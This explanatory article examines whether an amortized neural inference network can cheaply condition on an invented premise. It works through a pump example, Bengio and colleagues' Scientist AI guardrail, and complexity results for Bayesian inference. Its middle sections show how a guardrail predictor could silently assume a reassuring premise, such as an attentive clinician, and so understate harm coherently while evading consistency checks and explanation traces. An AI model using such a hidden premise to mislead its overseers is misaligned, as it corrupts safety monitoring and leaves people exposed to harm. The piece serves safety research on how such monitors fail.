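# Is it cheap for an amortized neural inference network to condition silently on invented evidence?

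## Conditioning, amortized inference and invented evidence

Conditioning on evidence means computing how probable something would be if that evidence were known to be true. A doctor who revises the chance of a disease after a positive test is conditioning on the test result. Statistical software usually does this by running an algorithm on an explicit model, starting afresh for each question. Amortized inference replaces the algorithm with a neural network that has been trained on many questions of the same kind and can answer a new one in a single run.

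The arithmetic doesn't include a check that the evidence is genuine in either case. A system could answer every question as though an unestablished premise were true, and return false answers that agree with one another. The amount of extra computation this takes matters to an argument in AI safety that consistent deception is computationally burdensome. That amount depends on how the system produces its answers.

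### A pump, an alarm and an inspection

Suppose that a pump is faulty (F) with probability 0.2. Three other facts depend on whether it is.

| Fact | Probability if the pump is faulty | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm sounds (A) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A leak follows (L) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| An inspection yesterday found the pump sound (I) | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that the alarm, the leak and the inspection are linked only through the pump's condition. Someone who already knew whether the pump was faulty would then learn nothing more about the leak or the inspection from the alarm.

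A joint probability is the probability that several things are all true. The probability that the pump is faulty and the alarm sounds is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that the pump is fine and the alarm sounds is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The alarm therefore sounds with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines the conditional probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E as P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or 69.2%. Statisticians call the 20% probability before the alarm the prior and the 69.2% probability after it the posterior.

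The probability of a leak depends on whether there is a fault. With no evidence, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116, or 11.6%. After an alarm, the posterior probability of a fault replaces the prior, so the probability of a leak rises to 0.692 × 0.5 + 0.308 × 0.02 = 0.352, or 35.2%.

The joint probability that the pump is faulty and passes the inspection is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the joint probability that it is sound and passes is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability of a fault given I is therefore 0.01 / 0.65, about 1.5%, and the leak risk drops to 2.7%. If the alarm also goes off, the joint probabilities are 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.009 for a faulty pump and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064 for a sound one, so the probability of a fault is 0.009 / 0.073, or 12.3%, and the leak risk is 7.9%.

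The premise of a clean inspection divides the odds of a fault by sixteen, whatever else is known, because a clean inspection is sixteen times as likely from a sound pump as from a faulty one (0.8 against 0.05). Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 64. After an alarm, odds of 9 to 4 become 9 to 64.

| Question | Without the premise | With the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pump faulty? | 20.0% | 1.5% |
| Will the alarm sound? | 26.0% | 11.2% |
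| Will there be a leak? | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| The alarm sounded: is the pump faulty? | 69.2% | 12.3% |
| The alarm sounded: will there be a leak? | 35.2% | 7.9% |
| The alarm stayed quiet: will there be a leak? | 3.3% | 2.1% |

### What makes a premise invented, and a distortion coherent

The right-hand column would still be correct arithmetic if the maintenance log had no entry for yesterday. A conditional probability measures confidence in a hypothesis "on the supposition that E is a fact", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and anyone can suppose anything that has a probability above zero. An invented premise is a proposition that a system treats as evidence when it answers, although nobody has grounds to count it as known. It could still be true, since somebody may have looked at the pump and forgotten to write it down.

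The invented column is also internally consistent. Conditional probabilities obey the laws of probability for any fixed piece of evidence, so the right-hand column passes every consistency check that the left-hand column passes. For example, the overall leak risk must equal the average of the risks with and without an alarm, weighted by how often the alarm sounds. Under the invented premise, that average is 0.112 × 7.9% + 0.888 × 2.1% = 2.7%, which matches the overall risk.

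A cruder lie, in which a system understated only the headline leak risk, at 2.7%, and answered everything else honestly, would fail the same check. The system would still put the chance of an alarm at 26% and the leak risk after an alarm at 35.2%. Multiplying those two figures gives a leak risk of at least 9.2%, so an auditor could easily find the contradiction. A coherent distortion is a set of false answers that together still obey the laws of probability. Conditioning on one invented premise produces such a set without anyone having to adjust the answers to each other.

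### Explicit models and amortized networks

The pump table is a small explicit model: it lists the variables and says how each depends on the others. The usual format for such models is the Bayesian network, a diagram with one node per variable and arrows from causes or predictors to whatever depends on them. As Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, sets out, the diagram lets the joint distribution (the probabilities of all complete combinations of facts) factor into one small piece per variable. For the pump:

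P(F, A, L, I) = P(F) × P(A | F) × P(L | F) × P(I | F)

Four yes-or-no facts have sixteen combinations, so an unstructured table would need fifteen separate numbers. The factored version needs seven: the 0.2 and the six entries in the first table.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, describe a query to such a model as having three parts: the variables of interest, the observed variables, and the observed values. To answer, an algorithm fixes the observed values and sums over every variable that is neither asked about nor observed. This is easy with four variables, but with hundreds the number of combinations becomes enormous. Deleu notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Practitioners therefore approximate. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through the possible combinations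 in many small random steps and records how often it visits each one. Variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the true posterior.

In their standard form these algorithms start over with every query. Gershman and Goodman call them "memoryless" because answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different questions. In an early alternative, *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) did computation up front on a Bayesian network so that a wide range of later queries would be fast. Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman (2016) then used neural networks for this in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*. Their system learns one function that takes an observation as input and returns an approximate posterior, whereas ordinary variational inference finds a separate approximation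 for each observation. The computationally intensive search happens during training, which adjusts the network's numerical weights and then leaves them fixed. After that, a new query needs one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output.

Amortization restricts what one can ask of a network. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) formally defines a learner as amortized if it can directly approximate the target distribution for any data and context drawn from a given joint distribution, with no further training and no extra approximation algorithm. A network's input interface is the set of conditions it learned to accept during training, and the definition gives no guarantee for conditions outside that set.

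Networks differ greatly in the range of evidence they can accept. A network that learned only to turn alarm readings into leak risks has no input for an inspection. In *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, Wu and Goodman (2022) hid a random subset of the variables in each training example and had the network fill them in, so that any combination of known and unknown variables is a valid input. A pump network trained this way would have four slots, each of which can hold "yes", "no" or "unknown". To ask about a leak after an alarm, someone enters "yes" in the alarm slot and "unknown" in the other three. To condition on the inspection too, they change the inspection slot to "yes". A network that reads English can accept an even wider range of evidence, since a premise can be any sentence.

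Even when a network has an input for the invented evidence, it may not condition on it correctly. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), which builds networks for grouped data, such as pupils within schools, reports that a network can typically handle varying numbers of groups only within the range used in training.

### Silent conditioning

An operator types that the alarm has sounded and asks how likely a leak is. If the reply is "8%, given yesterday's clean inspection", the operator can see the premise and check the log. Conditioning on the inspection is silent when the reply is just "8%" and the inspection appears nowhere in the visible query, the answer or any written reasoning.

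The query the operator sees may not be the full input. Software between the operator and the pump network could set the inspection slot to "yes" on every question without the operator seeing it. It is harder to say whether a network could do something equivalent without such software, and the answer depends on where inside the network the premise could be held.

"Silent" describes only what a single exchange leaves on the record. Silent conditioning can still be detected, because leaks would follow about 35 of every 100 alarms, and an operator who kept count would eventually notice that the 8% forecasts were far too low.

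### Exact and approximate answers

A neural network could at best come close to the exact pump figures. Part of the error arises because one function has to serve every input, so it fits any particular input less well than an approximation tuned to that input alone. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) calls this loss the amortization gap. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, a statistical review with simulation experiments, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) warn that accuracy and stability also degrade when the process behind the data differs from the one used in training.

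(An explicit model does not guarantee exactness, since MCMC is approximate too. But a user can let MCMC run longer to shrink its error, while a trained network returns the same answer however long the user is willing to wait.)

This complicates the word "coherent". If a network puts the leak risk at 12.5% when the true figure is 11.6%, and its estimate for the alarm is off by some other amount, its ordinary answers will already fail the averaging check slightly. It would be odd to hold its answers under the invented premise to a stricter standard, so the sensible test is whether they fit together about as well as its ordinary answers do.

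### One-time cost and marginal cost

An amortized network is trained once, and later queries reuse that training. In *From Mice to Trains* (2026), a paper on graph data, training a network on 480,000 simulated datasets took about 39 minutes. The trained network then drew posterior samples for 500 test graphs in a total of 0.92 seconds, while MCMC took 33 minutes. At those rates, the network's total time, including training, falls below MCMC's after roughly 590 graphs, and each further graph takes about two milliseconds instead of four seconds.

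The slower the alternative algorithm, the fewer fits are needed to make up for the network's training time. For one of the multilevel models mentioned above, training took about 12 hours on a desktop graphics processor. Each fit then took about 4 seconds, compared with about 35 minutes in Stan, a standard MCMC program, so the network saves time overall after about 21 fits. The largest difference here is in astronomy. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) deals with pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, and puts a typical MCMC analysis of one pair at about 45 hours on 80 processor cores. The network takes 0.45 milliseconds on one graphics processor, and its training used about as many runs of the physical model as MCMC typically needs for a single pair.

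Language models show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) estimates that training BLOOM, an open language model, used 433 megawatt-hours, about as much as 72 Australian households use in a year, and that generating a piece of text afterwards takes far less energy than boiling water for a cup of tea.

Shreshtth and colleagues describe a trained network as answering at "negligible marginal cost", by which they mean the whole cost of one more answer. The marginal cost of an invented premise is a narrower quantity: the extra computation per query of answering with the premise instead of without it. If a forward pass takes two milliseconds either way, the marginal cost of the premise is zero, however much the training cost. Write m for this marginal cost and K for any one-time cost of getting the premise into the system, such as retraining or editing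 the weights. Over N queries the premise then adds, per query,

K / N + m

An hour of extra training adds 3.6 milliseconds per query when spread over a million queries, and six minutes per query when spread over ten. A large K can therefore be trivial for a system in heavy use and prohibitive for one that answers only a handful of questions, whereas m stays the same at any volume.

Timings of the kind above rarely isolate m, but *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) comes close. It fits a model of how people make quick two-way decisions, and varies how many recorded decisions each dataset contains. MCMC took 7.5 seconds per dataset with 100 decisions and 39.3 seconds with 500. The network took 195 milliseconds for a batch of 100 datasets, regardless of how many decisions each one contained. Extra evidence therefore slowed MCMC but added no measurable time for the network. However, all of that evidence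 was of the kind the network had trained on and arrived through the ordinary input.

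## Stating the claim to be tested: is a coherent distortion expensive?

If extra evidence adds no measurable time to a network's answers, it is not obvious why consistent deception should require a lot of computing resources. The most developed argument that it does comes from work on the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate how probable statements are and have no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are pursuing the design at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal.

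The design centres on a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a question and some context in plain language and returns a probability. Training pushes that probability towards the Bayesian posterior, the answer that follows from a neutral prior and the training data. The Predictor can answer in a single forward pass, which makes it an amortized inference network. Alternatively, a second model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, the Predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the system averages over the results.

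One intended use of the Predictor is as a guardrail. It estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail works only if the Predictor doesn't systematically underestimate the probability of harm. Bengio and his co-authors gave one argument in 2025 that it won't, and a more formal one in 2026.

### Hidden goals lower a theory's probability twice

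In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) address the worry that some theories that explain the data might also encode hidden goals. They expect such theories to be less favored than other theories for two reasons.

One is length. They use a prior that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" divide that probability by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and they expect elaborate agentic behaviour to take many more bits than that.

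The other is accuracy. Adding a goal to a theory risks making its predictions worse, which lowers its likelihood (the probability it assigns to the observed data). The paper argues that the inference network is always short of computation, whether in network size, training time or run time, so any additional task, "such as coming up with a complex long-term plan for take-over", makes predictions less precise somewhere else.

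The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the two penalties multiply. Suppose a hidden goal adds ten bits to a theory and lowers the probability it gives to each of 1,000 observations by 1%. Its posterior probability is then 1/1,024 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one 24-millionth, of that of the same theory without the goal.

The authors add that this threat needs more research. Their choice of example also matters, because planning a takeover is plainly extra work, while treating one fixed sentence as true, such as "yesterday's inspection found the pump sound", may take hardly any. The length penalty would still apply, but it would be small because a short sentence needs few bits.

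### Many errors have to line up

The 2025 argument concerns theories inside the posterior, whereas *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) concerns the network that approximates the posterior. The paper treats the exact posterior as honest by definition, though it can still be mistaken. No real network matches it exactly, so the paper asks whether training could produce an imperfect Predictor that is dangerous.

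They define "dangerous" relative to a particular harmful event H, which the designers choose. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the log-odds of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. (The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't.) If the Predictor estimates that releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of H too far above what they would be if the system never answered. That final comparison uses probabilities from the exact posterior, not the Predictor.

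The safety argument then has three components, which the authors label S1, S2 and S3.

- S1 is that serious harm takes coordination. To bring about H, a Predictor must wrongly judge many actions safe, across many queries or users, and these judgements must fit with each other and with whatever cover story explains them. (The authors also allow for a few very large errors.) Harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause are outside the argument.
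- S2 is that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The authors sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of equal loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
- S3 is that training doesn't seek them out. The training process never rewards a Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world, a property the authors call consequence-invariance. Training might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, and C_bad is the most by which it can multiply their fraction within a band.

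Together these give the paper's main theorem. At any step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

In each band, the fraction of dangerous Predictors starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at R_shell × C_bad or less. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band at the start, and training multiplied that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

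The hard part is showing that the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice, and that their argument for a small R_shell hasn't been formally established for any specific scenario. They suggest that researchers could test it by searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim, although failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

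### Where 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ comes from

The intuition behind S2 is that coordination rarely happens by chance. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, argues that pursuing a lasting goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which a randomly initialized network is unlikely to make by chance.

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) illustrated this with the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough, and a player needs about a hundred such moves to win, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argued that Predictors that pursue goals make up a similarly tiny share of all possible Predictors.

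The 2026 paper applies the same arithmetic to a mental health chatbot. The Predictor is the guardrail, and H is severe psychological harm to a group of initially healthy users. Such harm would probably build up over many turns of conversation, so the guardrail would have to repeatedly let damaging replies through. The example assumes 100 safety-critical turns for each of 100 users, or 10,000 turns in total. It also assumes that one Predictor in a hundred makes the dangerous error on any given turn. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

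Bengio and colleagues call this an "unstructured independence heuristic" and say that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however the errors are related. Because the calculation relies on the heuristic and on an illustrative value of 0.01, 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ isn't an estimate of R_shell. Showing that the errors are correlated would remove the example's reason for expecting R_shell to be so small, but it wouldn't refute the theorem.

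An appendix gives a more careful version, in which the fraction of dangerous Predictors in a band B at training step t is at most

exp(K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B)

The last term, d_B Ψ_B, makes the bound small. Here d_B is roughly the number of questions a Predictor can answer, which is astronomically large, and Ψ_B is the rate at which dangerous patterns become rarer as that number grows. The other three terms make the bound larger. K_B(t) measures how well the features that training responds to happen to pick out dangerous Predictors, K_B^μ measures how much the real starting weights favour such Predictors compared with a neutral starting point, and N_H(B) is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. Dangerous Predictors are exponentially rare if d_B Ψ_B is much larger than the other three terms combined.

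### One premise can produce all the errors

The pump answers under the invented inspection were consistent with one another. The same holds for any premise and any number of questions, by the definition of conditional probability.

Let P be any coherent set of probabilities and E any premise with P(E) above zero. Let P_E(X) = P(X and E) / P(E), the probability of X given E. Then P_E is also coherent, because it obeys all three laws that define a coherent set of probabilities.

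1. No probability is negative. P(X and E) is never negative and P(E) is positive, so P_E(X) is never negative either.
2. Something certain has probability 1. If X is certain, P(X and E) equals P(E), and P_E(X) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.
3. If X and Y can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. "X and E" can't be true together with "Y and E", so their probabilities under P add up. Dividing everything by P(E) leaves the sum intact. (The same step works for an infinite list of alternatives.)

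Conditional questions work the same way. Under P_E, the probability of Y given X is P(X and Y and E) / P(X and E), which is the original probability of Y given both X and E. A system that adds E to the context of every question therefore gives answers that all come from one coherent distribution, without having to store its earlier answers or check new ones against them.

The Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which Bengio and colleagues count as a safeguard against strategies that depend on a persistent state. This safeguard doesn't protect against a fixed premise, because every query can start from the same premise without any memory of earlier ones.

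The averaging check on the pump's leak risk is an instance of the law of total probability, and the joint probabilities show why it survives the invented inspection:

| Event | Joint probability | Divided by 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, alarm and clean inspection | 0.00578 | 0.9% |
| Leak, no alarm and clean inspection | 0.01202 | 1.8% |
| Leak and clean inspection | 0.01780 | 2.7% |

The first two rows add up to the third. They still do after conditioning, because conditioning divides every joint probability by the same number, 0.65, which is the chance of a clean inspection.

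The same thing can happen with the chatbot. Suppose a Predictor treats it as true that a clinician reads every conversation the same day and steps in when something looks wrong. Many damaging replies would then look less dangerous than they are. If one Predictor in a million used this premise, and the premise was enough to get all 10,000 replies past the guardrail, the fraction making the whole pattern of errors would be at least one in a million. That figure is as hypothetical as the 0.01 in the original example, but it doesn't shrink as the number of turns grows, because the errors all have the same cause.

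A single premise might not be enough. Some replies could look harmful even with a clinician watching, and a real network might apply the premise to one question but not the next. The proof establishes coherence only for exact conditioning, which a particular network may not achieve.

### Asking about the premise

Coherence also makes the distortion vulnerable to a direct question about the invented evidence. If asked whether yesterday's inspection found the pump sound, a system that conditions on the clean inspection must give a probability of 100%, when the honest answer is 65%.

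The system can't answer this one question honestly and stay coherent. The honest leak risk without a clean inspection is 28.1%. If the system gave that figure and also put the chance of a clean inspection at 65%, the other 35% of cases would alone contribute 9.8 percentage points of leak risk, which contradicts an overall leak risk of 2.7%.

Questions that contradict the premise cause a different problem. If a system is certain that the inspection found the pump sound, it would have to divide by zero to calculate the probability of a leak given that the inspection did not. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that any answer to such a question counts as consistent, and propose that a guardrail reject questions whose conditions are impossible or extremely improbable.

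A distortion can avoid the division by zero by giving the premise a probability of 99.9% instead of 100%. The overall leak risk is then 0.999 × 2.7% + 0.001 × 28.1%, or about 2.8%, and the answer for a pump without a clean inspection is the undistorted 28.1%. These answers are still coherent, since a weighted average of two coherent distributions is coherent. But the network would still answer 99.9% if asked directly about the inspection, so an auditor who guesses the premise can detect the distortion.

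### How the 2026 paper deals with this case

Bengio and colleagues consider something close to the one-premise reply. They count a Predictor as dangerous if its errors come from giving a "hidden malicious-agent explanation" of the data more weight than the honest posterior does. They answer that sustained harm needs a structured pattern of errors, whatever the cause, and argue that such patterns are rare among Predictors with the same loss.

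The pattern does have to be structured, but it can still have a short description. All 10,000 false judgements in the chatbot example might follow from one sentence. So the disagreement is about whether networks that behave as if such a sentence were true are also rare, and we can't settle that from the number of false judgements alone.

The appendix allows for this. It defines the "harm coordination dimension" as the effective number of *independent* errors that must occur together, so 10,000 errors with one shared cause could count as one. It also notes that Ψ_B can shrink if harmful errors line up with "flat, high-volume directions", meaning ways in which a great many networks can differ with little effect on their loss. The algebra doesn't show whether an invented premise is one of those directions.

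For malicious explanations, the paper also argues that a posterior that really did model a malicious agent would give higher estimates of harm, so the guardrail would block more. This is a fair point about alarming premises, but it doesn't apply to reassuring ones, such as a clean inspection or an attentive clinician, which lower the estimates.

They also expect the Explainer to make deception harder. When the system answers through intermediate statements, training penalizes a Predictor if the probabilities of those statements don't fit together. A false "safe" verdict therefore can't be "plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free".

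With the pump, however, the steps can be consistent with each other. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the pump is faulty" as an intermediate statement. Conditioning on the invented inspection, the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 1.5%. It puts the leak risk at 50% if the pump is faulty and 2% if it isn't, which makes the overall risk 2.7%. The two conditional leak risks are honest estimates, the arithmetic is right, and the explanation never mentions the inspection. The trace would reveal the inspection only if the Explainer happened to propose a statement about it. Training can still penalize the 1.5% itself, which is far from the honest estimate of 20%.

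The underlying problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. Bengio and colleagues describe it as the challenge of making a model's outputs faithfully reflect its internal beliefs. They say their design only partly solves it, because a network could hold beliefs in a form that is never expressed as a statement. For the remaining risk, they rely on the claim that a hidden process would need a coherent pattern of errors, which they describe as "high-loss, coordinated behavior". Errors that all follow from a single premise are coordinated automatically, so in that case the claim depends on how much loss the premise adds.

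(The premise might also come from outside the Predictor, in software that edits its inputs. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on Bengio's proposals, makes a related point: the guarantee covers a predictor without surrounding software, and keeping it that way is a matter of governance.)

### Three meanings of "costly"

It is easy to talk past each other here, because "costly" can refer to three quantities that don't have to move together.

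Run-time computation is the marginal cost m. It can be zero even if the premise makes every answer badly wrong.

The second quantity is the complexity of the weights, meaning how much information it takes to specify a network that uses the premise on the right questions. It concerns how rare such networks are, not how slowly they run. The 2026 argument that dangerous Predictors are sparse is about this quantity. The ten-bit example from 2025 is similar, but it measures the length of a theory in the posterior. Bengio and colleagues keep the prior over theories separate from the distribution of randomly initialized networks, so a short premise isn't necessarily common among networks.

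Training loss here means how much a distortion worsens the score that training tries to improve. In the Scientist AI design, only the honest posterior has zero loss, so every distortion adds some, however coherent. Suppose training scores answers by log loss, which penalizes giving low probability to what actually happens. Answering 2.7% when the honest leak risk is 11.6% then adds about 0.12 bits per leak question on average. If one training question in a thousand is about leaks and the other answers are unaffected, the average loss rises by only 0.00012 bits. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety-relevant questions a minimum share of the weight, which keeps such a distortion from becoming negligible just because those questions are rare.

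They write that their constraints make "coordinated deception costly", meaning that such Predictors are rare and that training penalizes their errors. The 2025 paper comes closest to a claim about run-time computation when it points out that the inference network is short of computation. But neither argument includes an estimate of m, so a measurement showing that m is zero would answer only the point about the shortage. We also couldn't infer how fast such a network would run from evidence that such networks are rare.

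### The order of checks

Someone judging a particular network can save effort by taking the questions in this order.

1. Decide which cost the safety argument depends on. If it claims that the network lacks the computation to keep up a distortion, the quantity to measure is m. If it claims that training is unlikely to produce the distortion, measure the complexity of the weights and the training loss instead.
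2. Check whether the network accepts the premise as input. If it does, run the same questions with and without the premise and compare the computation.
3. If the visible query doesn't contain the premise, work out whether it would sit in surrounding software or inside the network.
4. If the input interface can't express the premise, identify the substitute, such as repeated sampling, a search or further training. Estimate K and m for that substitute and divide K by the number of queries it would serve.
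5. Test whether the answers are coherent. Ask about distant consequences of the premise as well as obvious ones, ask about the premise itself, and compare any contradictions with those in the network's ordinary answers. A network that applies the premise only to the obvious questions is cheap to run but hasn't produced a coherent distortion.
6. Add the costs that a count of forward passes leaves out: finding a premise that moves the answers in the intended direction, recognizing when to use it, and the extra loss if the network also uses it during training.

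## The cost of adding a premise in an explicit Bayesian model

In an explicit Bayesian model, adding a premise means fixing the value of one more variable. Anyone can count the inference steps with and without the premise, which gives a baseline for judging neural networks.

Inference in Bayesian networks is intractable in general, but an honest system has to do inference too, so the general intractability results don't show that consistent deception is harder than honesty.

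### What the hardness results prove

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a Bayesian network can encode any satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. An algorithm that answered every query quickly would therefore solve all of these problems quickly. This is a worst-case result, and *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that it assumes the network can have any structure and any subset of its variables can serve as evidence.

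Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make inference easy in general. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that two kinds of approximation to a true probability p are NP-hard to find. An absolute approximation lies within a fixed distance ε of p. A relative approximation lies between p / (1 + ε) and p(1 + ε), so it has to be more precise when p is small. Randomized algorithms can't reliably find either kind in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) unless they can do the same for every problem in NP, which complexity theorists doubt. Dagum and Luby (1997) note in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that a single piece of evidence is enough to make approximation this hard.

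That result depends on conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. When the probabilities are less extreme, a randomized algorithm from the same 1997 paper finds a relative approximation in polynomial time. Huggins states the condition as a limit on the factor by which a change in a variable's parents can multiply the probability of any of its values. In the pump network, the largest such factor is 25, for a leak, whose probability can rise from 0.02 to 0.5. If a variable follows logically from others, its probabilities are 0 and 1, so the factor is infinite.

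Roth (1993; journal version 1996) connected these queries to counting in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*. If every combination of truth values is equally likely, the probability that a formula is true is the number of its solutions divided by the number of combinations. Roth showed that counting the solutions is intractable even for some formulas that are easy to satisfy, such as monotone formulas, which contain "and" and "or" but no "not". Making every variable true satisfies any monotone formula, yet nobody knows an efficient way to count all the solutions. For most of the restricted classes that Roth studied, even approximating the count is intractable.

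None of these theorems compares a query that includes a premise with the same query without it. To make that comparison, we need to know which steps of an inference algorithm take most of the time.

### Variable elimination and treewidth

Variable elimination is a standard exact method. It works on the tables of probabilities that make up the model.

1. For each piece of evidence, keep only the table entries that match it.
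2. Pick a variable that is neither observed nor asked about, and multiply together all the tables that mention it.
3. Sum the product over that variable's values. The variable disappears and leaves behind a new table over its neighbours, meaning the variables that shared a table with it.
4. Repeat until only the variable in question is left, then scale the remaining numbers so that they add up to 1.

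The order of elimination doesn't affect the answer, but it can greatly affect the amount of computation. Suppose 31 instruments depend on the pump as the alarm does, and someone wants to know how likely a particular one is to go off. Each of the other 30 shares a table only with the pump, so eliminating them first never involves more than four numbers at a time. Eliminating the pump first means multiplying all 31 instrument tables together, and the result has an entry for every combination of the 31 readings, which is more than two billion entries.

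The pump causes this because eliminating a variable links all its neighbours to each other (Peyrard, Cros and colleagues, 2015, *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*). If each variable has K possible values and the eliminated variable has d neighbours at that point, the step takes on the order of K^(d+1) operations. With yes-or-no variables, each extra neighbour doubles the work.

The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when its turn comes. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest width that any order can achieve. (For a Bayesian network, the relevant graph links each variable to its parents, and also links parents that share a child, because they appear in the same table.) With n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, the best order therefore takes on the order of

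n × 2^(w+1)

operations. The number of variables only multiplies the cost, while the treewidth is in the exponent. A tree has treewidth 1 however large it is, and a rectangular grid has a treewidth equal to its shorter side. A grid of 5 by 1,000 contains 5,000 variables, but no step needs a table with more than 64 entries. A grid of 40 by 40 has only 1,600 variables and needs tables with about 2.2 trillion.

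Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, so practitioners use rules of thumb, such as eliminating whichever variable adds the fewest new links. A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the exponential growth. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time, provided that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case (the Exponential Time Hypothesis). Their proof doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for a particular class of networks with other structure to exploit.

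An algorithm can often skip part of the network. A variable drops out if neither it nor anything that depends on it has been observed or queried, because its probabilities then sum to 1. The relevant treewidth is that of the remaining network. If it is w₀ without the premise and w₁ with it, adding the premise multiplies the computation by roughly 2^(w₁ − w₀). The exponent can be negative, zero or positive.

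### Premises that make the query cheaper

Suppose the invented premise is that the pump is sound. The first table then gives the leak risk as 2%, with no arithmetic needed. The alarm no longer matters, because it was only informative about the pump.

The saving can be much larger in a bigger model. Peyrard and colleagues use the example of a pest that spreads between crop fields. A simplified version has 400 fields in a 20-by-20 square, each infested or clean, with direct links only between adjacent fields. Its treewidth is 20, and its largest table has about two million entries. Adding the premise that every field in the tenth column is clean cuts the square in two, so a question about a field further east involves only a 20-by-10 block. That block has treewidth 10, and its largest table has 2,048 entries. Computing the false answer therefore takes about a thousandth of the work of computing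 the correct one.

Suermondt and Cooper's *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets* studies an older inference method that relies on the same effect to handle networks with loops. The algorithm picks a set of variables, the loop cutset, such that fixing their values breaks every loop. It then runs a fast method for loop-free networks once for each combination of those values and averages the results. If the cutset has ten yes-or-no variables, the algorithm needs 1,024 runs, but only one if a premise fixes all ten.

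### Premises that leave the cost almost unchanged

An explicit Bayesian model needs seven operations to compute the risk of a leak after an alarm: four multiplications, two additions and a division. Also conditioning on the clean inspection adds two multiplications, one for a faulty pump and one for a sound pump, bringing the total to nine.

It can avoid even those two by replacing the stored 20% chance of a fault with 1.5%. Every later question about the pump, the alarm or the leak then takes exactly as many steps as it would have with the original 20%. In the notation used earlier, the one-time work K is a handful of operations and the extra work per question m is zero.

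Large tree-shaped networks behave similarly. In *Logarithmic-Time Updates and Queries in Probabilistic Networks*, Delcher, Grove and colleagues distinguish the time it takes to absorb new evidence from the time it takes to answer a query. The conventional algorithm can record evidence in constant time, but each query then takes time proportional to the size of the network. Their algorithm first builds a hierarchy of progressively smaller versions of the network, after which both operations take time proportional to the logarithm of its size. For a network of a million variables, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. Adding an invented premise takes one such update, and later queries take as long as they would have without it.

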